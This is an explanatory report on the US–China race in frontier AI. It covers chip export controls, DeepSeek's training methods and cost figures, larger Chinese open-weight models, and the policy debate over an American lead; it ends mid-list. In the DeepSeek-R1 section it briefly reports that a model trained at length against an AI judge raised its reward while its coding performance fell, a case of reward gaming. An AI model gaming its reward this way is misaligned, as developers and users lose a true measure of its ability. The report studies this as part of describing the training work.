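# The US–China contest over frontier AI and the fear of an authoritarian lead

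## Frontier AI companies, chips and export controls: the basics

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. At the end of 2024 only American companies built such models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and most observers expected them to stay far ahead. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released R1, which rivalled the best American models, and other Chinese developers followed. Governments, companies and researchers have since argued about how large the American lead is, whether US limits on chip sales preserve it, and what would happen if it disappeared.

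Those limits are export controls, which require a seller to get a US government licence before sending listed chips, tools or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Chip rules can affect who has the best AI because of how developers make and run models.

### Training, running and compute

A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write a program and describe a photograph, while older software did one job. The model is a network of simple calculating nodes, and each connection between nodes has a strength, called a weight. Large models have hundreds of billions of these weights, also called parameters.

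The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, gives a standard account of how training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the network's output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on worked examples from a particular field and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, as in mathematics and code.

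Running the finished model, called inference, is a separate and continuing cost because every user request takes computation. "Reasoning" models use more because they generate a long series of intermediate steps before the final answer.

Compute is the processing power used to develop and run AI models, and a developer short of it has to ration. Chips that are serving customers cannot also train the next model, and researchers need chips for experiments long before any final training run. The way developers divide their compute has also changed quickly. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay on whether the US could slow down by Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and was on course for 55 percent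 by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67 percent to 7 over the same period. It is no longer accurate to describe AI development as one giant pre-training run followed by use that takes little compute.

More compute gives better models in a fairly predictable way. As developers increase compute, model size and data together, the model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, and researchers call this relation a scaling law. In its simplest form, leaving aside the error that no model can remove, it reads

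E = a × C^(−b)

where E is the error, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. The exponent b is small, so returns per unit diminish. Suppose it is 0.05: ten times the compute then lowers the error by about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent takes ten times as much again. The curve predicts average error and says little about when a particular skill will appear. Some skills have arrived in sudden jumps while the average improved steadily.

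Developers have kept progress going by spending much more each year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six a year. That wide range comes from a 2024 study. If reaching some capability takes 100 units of compute this year, it should take between about 17 and 50 next year, so a country with fewer chips can reach the same capability later with less compute. A chip shortage would therefore tend to cause delay, and much of the argument between the two sides is about how long that delay would be.

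### Why a few US firms came to lead

Cost is the main reason so few companies build frontier AI models. By the end of 2025 a frontier training run cost about $500 million in compute alone, and the *International AI Safety Report* cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Few organisations can spend that much on a product that may be out of date within a year. Google and Meta can use their own data centres and the profits from their existing businesses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have raised the money from investors and large cloud companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lead, with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI close behind.

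AI researchers have gone where the money and chips are. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Researchers also prefer places where they can test their ideas without waiting for computing time. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. The American lead therefore depends partly on Chinese scientists, who made up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

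The leading three also keep the weights of their best models private. Users of these closed models send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, but never receive the model itself. This protects the investment because a rival cannot simply copy the file. The protection is imperfect because of distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, described distillation as legal and common in many countries, but unable to reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. US labs call it a "distillation attack" when someone does it at scale against their terms of service.

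Critics call the resulting arrangement an oligopoly, a market in which a few sellers control most of the supply. They object partly on commercial grounds, because customers with few alternatives have to accept the sellers' prices and conditions. Their larger objection is political, that a handful of private executives decide who may use the most capable systems, what those systems will refuse to do, and how fast the next ones arrive, while most of the people affected have no vote. Defenders reply that a technology this expensive will have few makers under any policy, and that a government can supervise five companies more easily than fifty.

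However, a firm can have the best model in the world and still have little power over prices if a model from six months ago is good enough for most customers and someone else gives it away. Chinese developers have put the American firms in roughly this position. In a Fortune commentary, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

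### The Chinese labs and open weights

China's AI developers fall into two groups. The first is large technology companies with other sources of income. These include Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; Tencent; ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which runs one of China's most popular chatbots; and Xiaomi, better known for its phones, which now makes models too. The second group is start-ups, which are smaller and depend more heavily on each release. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (maker of GLM), and MiniMax. Moonshot rents most of the computing power it trains on and looks for it abroad first, so it is more exposed than the others to US rules on foreign data centres.

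Most of these companies publish the weights of their best models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a model as open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. The developer may keep the training data and training method secret. "Open source" strictly requires more than this, although journalists and companies often use the terms interchangeably.

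Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, modify it and build a business on it without paying the developer or asking permission, which is a large benefit to universities and small firms. Once the developer has released the model, it cannot recall it, see how people use it, or stop them from training away its safeguards. The developer also has trouble earning money from the model. Partly for this reason, China's AI industry is small and poor compared with the American one, though inventive and talented, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit whose podcast has argued for slowing AI development where safety requires it.

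### The chip supply chain

AI progress depends on data and algorithms as well as compute, but a government can do little to keep data and algorithms within its borders. Algorithms spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and Qian points out that American and Chinese labs pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Cheap power makes less efficient chips easier to run, but it cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack.

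Those chips come from a short chain of companies, most of them in the United States or allied or friendly countries. Nvidia, in California, designs the processors that most AI developers use, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced of these machines. Each processor also needs stacks of very fast memory beside it so that it doesn't sit idle waiting for data. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of that memory, and specialised packaging companies join the parts together. China has firms at several of these stages, including Huawei, its best-known designer of AI chips, but Chinese factories use older machines and cannot make enough of the fast memory.

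A supply chain this narrow gives the US government several places to intervene. It can forbid Nvidia to sell a finished chip. It can also act earlier in the chain, because US law lets it regulate foreign companies' products that rely on American designs, software or tools. The latest rule, for instance, tightens the conditions on chip factories and packaging companies, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out. It also places duties on firms outside the United States that own the chips after export, such as data centre operators, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

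The export controls have weak points. They depend on allies whose companies lose sales, such as the Netherlands, which has joined the United States in blocking ASML's best machines from China since 2019. They also give Chinese buyers and the Chinese state a reason to pay for domestic substitutes. And a company in Beijing can use chips without importing them by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, a practice that lawyers call remote access.

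### Three disputed questions

Benchmarks, sets of test problems that yield a score for each model, are the most direct evidence of capability, while data on usage, prices and revenue show whether a lead in capability also gives firms a hold on the market. How large the gap between American and Chinese models looks depends on the measure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, whereas American analysts usually count how many months the best Chinese model is behind. Both can be accurate, because a few points on a test may take many months to gain.

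The evidence on whether export controls work includes the texts of the rules, trade and court records of how buyers got around them, estimates of how much compute each country has, and Chinese developers' reports about their own training. Many of the people who supply this evidence gain from a particular answer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said the controls failed, and his company would profit from selling more chips to China. The American labs that ask for tighter controls compete with the firms those controls restrict. A good test also has to compare China's progress with what it would have been without the controls, which nobody can observe directly.

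No authoritarian government yet leads in frontier AI, so the effects of such a lead can only be studied indirectly. Researchers have tested Chinese models for censorship and weak safeguards, and others have studied how authoritarian states already use AI for surveillance and control. Government restrictions on access to models show how a leading state might treat the countries that depend on it. Work on the lead itself is limited to formal models of AI races and written scenarios, whose conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

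This last question already affects policy inside the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead the Chinese Communist Party, and should therefore make that lead as large as they can. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If no lead ever counts as sufficient, Amodei's condition for slowing down can never be met in practice, and the case for pacing becomes a reason to race first.

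As of late November 2026, the American labs are still ahead, and their Chinese rivals face new obstacles. A BIS (2026) rule that took effect on 19 November aims to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on chip shipments. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Z.ai is behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American firms have become better at blocking distillation, and that Moonshot expects much longer intervals between major releases if it loses all its overseas computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also sees a risk that the Chinese labs will fall further behind.

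## What Chinese developers reported about building their models

Most of what outsiders know about how Chinese labs built strong models with fewer chips comes from the labs' own technical reports. DeepSeek's are unusually detailed. Its reports on V3 and R1 describe each network's design, the training steps, and the type and number of chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose far less about their models. DeepSeek also releases the weights, so anyone can check its account of a model's size and structure, but readers have to take its word on the training data, hardware and cost.

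DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024, a month before R1. It made R1 by training V3's base network further, so most of R1's cost and much of its design come from V3.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saves computation

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a network with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion, or 5.5 percent, work on any one token. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Large parts of the network consist of many small subnetworks, the "experts". For each token, a routing component scores the experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, while a shared part processes every token. In simplified form, the output of such a layer is

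output = u + shared(u) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(u)

where u is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point and gᵢ is the weight on expert i, which is zero for every expert outside the top eight. V3 therefore does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic per token that a conventional "dense" network of the same total size would need. The real gain is smaller, because a dense network of that size would probably perform better. The design also does little for storage, since the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters.

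If routing sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others can sit idle. Developers usually correct this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects only which experts receive a token, not the weights gᵢ.

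V3 also uses less memory. To relate a new token to earlier ones, a model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far. V3 instead stores one short compressed list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. In a layer with 128 parallel attention units that each use 128 numbers, the conventional method stores 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. A compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record position, takes 576, about 1/57 as many. This helps mostly at inference, where memory limits how many users a chip can serve at once.

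DeepSeek also trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This doubles the theoretical speed of the main calculations and cuts memory use. However, 8 bits can represent at most 256 values, so one unusually large number can cause all the numbers that share its scale to be rounded coarsely. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that its chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. To reduce these errors, it wrote code that moves the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 additions. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error from higher-precision training. DeepSeek kept the higher precision for the most sensitive parts of V3, including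 the router and the attention calculations.

Some of DeepSeek's engineering was a response to the limits of its chips, Nvidia H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China after the first US restrictions, as a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly travel between them, and DeepSeek calculated that communication would take about as long as computation. Its engineers wrote a schedule that runs the two at the same time, limited each token to at most four eight-chip servers, and reserved 20 of each chip's processing units for moving data.

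This looks like adaptation to export controls, and some wider evidence supports that reading. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards model compression, more efficient inference and other ways of saving compute after the controls of October 2022. The evidence is correlational, though, and cheap models would have been commercially attractive even without the controls.

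### The "$6 million" calculation

The figure that made DeepSeek famous is a multiplication from the V3 report. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. DeepSeek reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. It then assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek ran pre-training on 2,048 H800s in a little under two months. The dollar figure is what renting those chips for the final run would have cost at the assumed rate. DeepSeek said in the same passage that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data, but most retellings omitted this.

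The list of omissions is long:

- failed and abandoned runs, and the small experiments that settled the design
- salaries
- collecting and cleaning the training data
- buying the chips, and the buildings and networks around them
- serving the finished model to users

The headline figure excludes the cost of buying the chips. If each H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 of them cost about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure, although DeepSeek could reuse them for later models. The figure also excludes the cost of training an early R1-series model, from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning skill into V3 during post-training. This is partly why V3's post-training appears to have cost only $10,000.

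A standard rule of thumb gives a check on the GPU-hours. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two when the network makes its prediction and four when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That works out to about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip over the reported pre-training hours, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. Well-run training often reaches that level, so the claimed hours were enough to do the claimed work. But the check depends on DeepSeek's own token count, and an understated count could also pass it.

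Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model from July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is a dense network with 405 billion parameters, so the same rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, between eleven and twelve times V3's total. Both models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, so almost all the difference comes from V3's smaller number of active parameters. DeepSeek reported that V3 nevertheless beat the other open models of the time.

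That ratio compares DeepSeek with Meta and does not apply to the United States as a whole. Meta had chosen a dense design, and the closed labs have not published the numbers needed to calculate the ratio for them. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with the $500 million that a frontier run cost by the end of 2025 is even more misleading, because the second figure is from a year later and for a much larger model.

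### DeepSeek-R1 and problems with checkable answers

R1 added a way of training a model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained from V3's base network by reinforcement learning alone. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek used problems whose answers a program could check, either by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running the generated code against tests. It gave an equal reward for using the required format. DeepSeek supplied no worked solutions and did not reward one style of reasoning over another.

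For each question the model generated 16 answers, and the algorithm compared them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where rᵢ is the reward for answer i and Aᵢ decides how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. Leave the format reward aside and suppose that four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the question contributes nothing, so the problems have to be hard but not hopeless. The older method that this one replaced trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. DeepSeek uses the group's average for that job and saves the memory and computation.

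Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score reached 86.7 percent. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

DeepSeek presents these habits as emerging from the right incentives. This account is fair but incomplete, because the base network's training text included a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek itself says this gave the model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Part of a late jump in the score coincided with a change that let the model write answers twice as long. The test questions may also have leaked into the training text, since the 2024 AIME took place before V3's data ended in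 July of that year. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions word for word, but acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases.

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and its reasoning was hard to follow. To make the released R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, trained on the whole set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The extra stages barely changed the AIME score, which ended at 79.8 percent. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's replies, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

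Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check whether an answer is right. For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek had to use another model as the judge. It found that long training against such a judge raised the reward while performance on coding problems fell, so it used these rewards only in the last 400 steps. On a standard test of fixing real bugs, R1 scored 49.2 percent, a modest improvement on V3's 42.0 percent. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking each attempt took so long.

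In September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, with a cost table that the January version had lacked. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and R1 on the same number for about 80. Creating training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour. CTV News correctly reported that this was much lower than the figures for American rivals, but the comparison can easily be misread. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that the $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. Together they come to about $5.9 million, with the same omissions as before.

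Peer review probably checked the method more thoroughly than the costs. Referees can ask for missing details and judge whether the results support the claims, but they do not audit a company's accounts. The table also leaves out the preparatory work, which DeepSeek did with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's A100 chips. DeepSeek therefore had Nvidia hardware other than the H800s. The US began restricting A100 sales to China in 2022, but a Chinese company could have bought the chips legally before then, so owning some does not prove a violation.

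The origin of the training data is harder to settle. DeepSeek says that V3's base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. It concedes that many of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 learned indirectly from some of OpenAI's work, but it denies deliberately adding such text during the final stage of pre-training. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek also denied that R1's success depended on rivals' outputs. American labs have alleged deliberate distillation. Examining the released weights cannot resolve the dispute, because they do not include a list of the training texts.

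Other developers can test the recipe, since DeepSeek published the equations, settings and weights. DeepSeek also showed that reasoning skill can be passed to other models cheaply. It trained six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, and they became much better at reasoning. The experiment supports DeepSeek's claims about its method. It also shows why a lab that sells access to a reasoning model would worry about someone collecting its answers to train another model.

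### The larger models of 2025 and 2026

Chinese labs have since built much larger networks on the same design. The sizes below come from DeepSeek's own reports and, for the other companies, from researchers who ran the models or examined their files. A medical study, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), gives the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. The Japanese benchmark *J-tau* (2026) gives the size of Qwen3.5, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a competing family of open models, gives those of GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3. The details of Kimi K3 come from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

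| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5, largest version listed (2026) | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (2026) | 753 billion | 40–55 billion | 5–7% |
| MiniMax M3 (2026) | 428 billion | 23 billion | 5.4% |
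| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro also has about a trillion parameters, according to *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. Across nine open-weight models, those with more total parameters tended to score higher on the test (a correlation of 0.82), but DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash beat both MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Kimi K2.6 with about half their parameters. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than K3, which is the same size, purely because of further post-training.

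K3, the largest of these models, offers some outside confirmation of DeepSeek's methods. According to its public configuration file, its router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and 69 of its 93 layers use a technique that Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size however long the text becomes. The other 24 layers use a variant of the compressed attention in V3, so that the model can still look back at particular earlier tokens. Because Moonshot competes with DeepSeek and has every reason to choose the best available design, its use of DeepSeek's idea in its flagship model is better evidence that the idea works than DeepSeek's own test scores.

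K3's training cost is much less clear. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), left the details of training to a later technical report. Moonshot claims that its changes produced about 2.5 times as much improvement per unit of compute as its previous model achieved. By the rule of thumb, every ten trillion tokens of training text would take about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice what V3 needed in total. Moonshot charged customers $3 for input and $15 for output, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts with R1's steep discount to American models.

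DeepSeek put most of its effort for V4 into handling long texts. Models that work through a task over many steps build up long records, and with ordinary attention the computation grows with the square of the length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two shortcuts that the model alternates between. One merges the stored entries for neighbouring tokens and uses only a selection of the merged entries. The other merges far more tokens into each entry but uses all the entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per new token as the previous version, V3.2, and a tenth of the memory for stored entries. DeepSeek also stores the experts' weights in 4 bits, half as many as V3 used in its main calculations.

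Another change in V4 makes training more stable, which saves compute because a failed run wastes all the work done since the last usable copy of the model. DeepSeek widened the channel that carries information between layers, but found that the signal could then grow out of control in deep networks. It fixed this by requiring the matrix that mixes the channel's strands to have no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns to add up to one. This keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal, however many layers it passes through.

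V4's post-training extends the R1 recipe. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, multi-step tasks and other fields, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning. It then distilled these models of its own into a single model. The single model generated its own answers, and training moved its choice of each next token towards what the specialists would have chosen.

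The compute estimates are striking. V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is three times V3's total, but only about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. The smaller V4-Flash comes out at 2.5 × 10²⁴, less than V3, yet DeepSeek says V4-Flash's base network beats V3.2's on most of the company's internal tests. The rule covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which now takes a much larger share of developers' compute. It also ignores the extra compute needed for long texts. The true totals must therefore be higher, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate by how much.

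DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro is three to six months behind the best American models in reasoning. Companies seldom volunteer that they are behind, so this is more believable than a claim to have caught up would be, but the estimate still rests on tests that DeepSeek chose and ran.

Efficiency gains this large weaken chip controls, but they are a poor way to overtake the American labs, because publication gives everyone the same methods. V4, for example, uses Muon, a procedure for updating a model's weights. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and his colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Moonshot's researchers adapted it to large models in 2025. American labs can also use DeepSeek's techniques, and they have many more chips to run them on.

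### Nvidia chips and the Huawei claims

China's government wants its developers to depend less on Nvidia, so claims that a model "runs on" Huawei's Ascend chips attract attention. These claims often refer to inference, which is easier than training. A modest number of chips can serve a finished model, and if one fails, the others keep working. Training uses thousands of connected chips for weeks, and one faulty link or calculation can stop the whole run.

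Huawei has made the clearest claim to have trained a large model on Chinese hardware. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. That would make the model similar in size to V3. Huawei sells the chips, so it benefits from the claim.

By contrast, the Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while keeping Huawei's chips for inference. The V3 report helps explain the difficulty. Much of V3's efficiency came from code that DeepSeek wrote for one Nvidia chip, including the low-level instructions that move data between processors and the workaround for imprecise addition. A developer that switches to Ascend has to redo that work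 for different hardware, which causes delays.

Released weights can't be used to check any of this, because either company's chips could have produced the same file. Even if a lab truthfully said it trained on Nvidia hardware, readers would not know where the chips were or who owned them, since labs such as Moonshot rent much of their compute. Purchase records, data-centre leases and customs data are better evidence of location and ownership than anything a developer writes about its own model.

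## How the Chinese models changed the policy arguments

In 2024, before DeepSeek's success, three American texts argued for keeping China behind in AI. The best Chinese models were still about a year behind, so no one yet had to explain how a Chinese lab had nearly caught up.

### The case for a democratic lead before R1

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the starkest version of the case in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would compress decades of military research into a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as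 decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He also argues that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising.

Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to check its systems, while a country two months ahead could not. He expected any treaty to fail because either side could break it and win within months, so he proposed that the United States first make its victory certain and then offer China terms. He partly acknowledged a flaw in this plan, which is that a larger lead gives the leader more time for safety work but also gives its rival more reason to attack the leader's data centres. He expected "tremendous" incentives to strike first, and these are strongest for a government that is about to fall behind for good.

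Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that China could compete, but so far it has not done so in the way he expected. He thought it would rely on Chinese-made chips, enormous power stations and stolen American algorithms. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips and published the methods its engineers had worked out, though American labs dispute how much it also took from their models' answers. Aschenbrenner had also thought that Western labs' better methods might soon give them an advantage equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. An advantage of that size looked doubtful after DeepSeek released V3 and R1. He also has a financial stake in AI. After OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University.

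OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar case in a Washington Post op-ed that July, summarised in *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024). Altman saw a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian states, with "no third option". He asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. He also called for continuing dialogue with China.

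In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente". He saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy by itself, since it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He therefore argued that a coalition of democracies should secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and delay its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share its benefits with countries that supported the coalition, until even adversaries found it better to join than to compete. Amodei called this his current guess at the best strategy.

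Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was self-defeating. He argued that it went against American security interests, whatever one's politics, because the race would probably end with a system that neither side controlled. *Current Affairs*, a left-wing American magazine, later attacked the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It pointed out that Amodei's company was supplying powerful AI to an American government that had just invaded another country.

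In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned against describing AI development as a race. They argued that in a real race, developers would skimp on safety and losing states might resort to force. Talk of a race could also do harm even if nobody was racing yet, because officials who believed it would share less, treat caution as defeat, and so start one.

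Their argument assumes that each government reacts to the other. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave some evidence of this in his 2026 testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. He said American chip restrictions shocked Chinese officials into making semiconductor self-sufficiency a priority. But those officials were reacting to trade rules, and it is harder to show that speeches and op-eds have the same effect. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei said that two hostile states would race by default whatever anyone said. He guessed that agreements might make AI 10 percent safer, and thought only compelling proof of a danger to both countries would achieve much more.

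### January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. The following Monday, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, wiping out $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in Wall Street history, according to MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US*. Westbrook (2025), in *US exceptionalism has a flipside*, reported that investors also sold shares in cable-makers and electricity suppliers, expecting cheaper models to need fewer data centres. On Tuesday, Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent.

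The fall in share prices is poor evidence about the technology, because DeepSeek had published its $5.6 million figure for the cost of training V3 a month earlier and investors had ignored it.

On the day before the crash, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957. Albergotti (2025), in *The real DeepSeek revelation*, recalled hearing Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, use the phrase about DeepSeek more than two weeks before the crash, when R1 had not yet been released. The comparison fits the surprise R1 caused better than it fits R1's technical position, because the Soviet Union had reached orbit first, while R1 followed o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024.

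Commentators drew incompatible lessons from R1. Some concluded that export controls had failed or even backfired. The Daily Beast's *Chinese AI Upstart Sparks $1 Trillion Market Rout* attributed DeepSeek's efficient use of chips to US sanctions. Others thought the controls had not had time to work, because DeepSeek could have bought many of its chips before the rules tightened in October 2023. That week, Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that the government should strengthen the controls and add tariffs, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*.

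Investors had expected American labs to profit by charging for access to frontier models that few other companies could afford to build. Fortune (2025) wrote that R1 put this in doubt because DeepSeek was giving away a comparable model.

R1 alone could not show which explanation was right, but they lead to different predictions. If the controls had failed, Chinese labs should have stayed close to the American labs as training runs grew. If the controls were merely slow to take effect, the gap should have widened once Chinese labs needed more chips than they had stockpiled. Neither outcome would settle the doubt about the American labs, which is mainly about prices and customers.

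### Amodei's argument for tighter controls

Within days Amodei gave the fullest answer to those who thought the controls had failed. The argument of Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, runs as follows:

1. *More training compute gives steadily better models.* As an illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. (Empirical.)
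2. *The cost of any given capability falls by roughly four times a year, and companies spend the savings on better models.* (Empirical, though the rate is his guess.)
3. *DeepSeek's low cost was in line with that trend.* (Empirical.)
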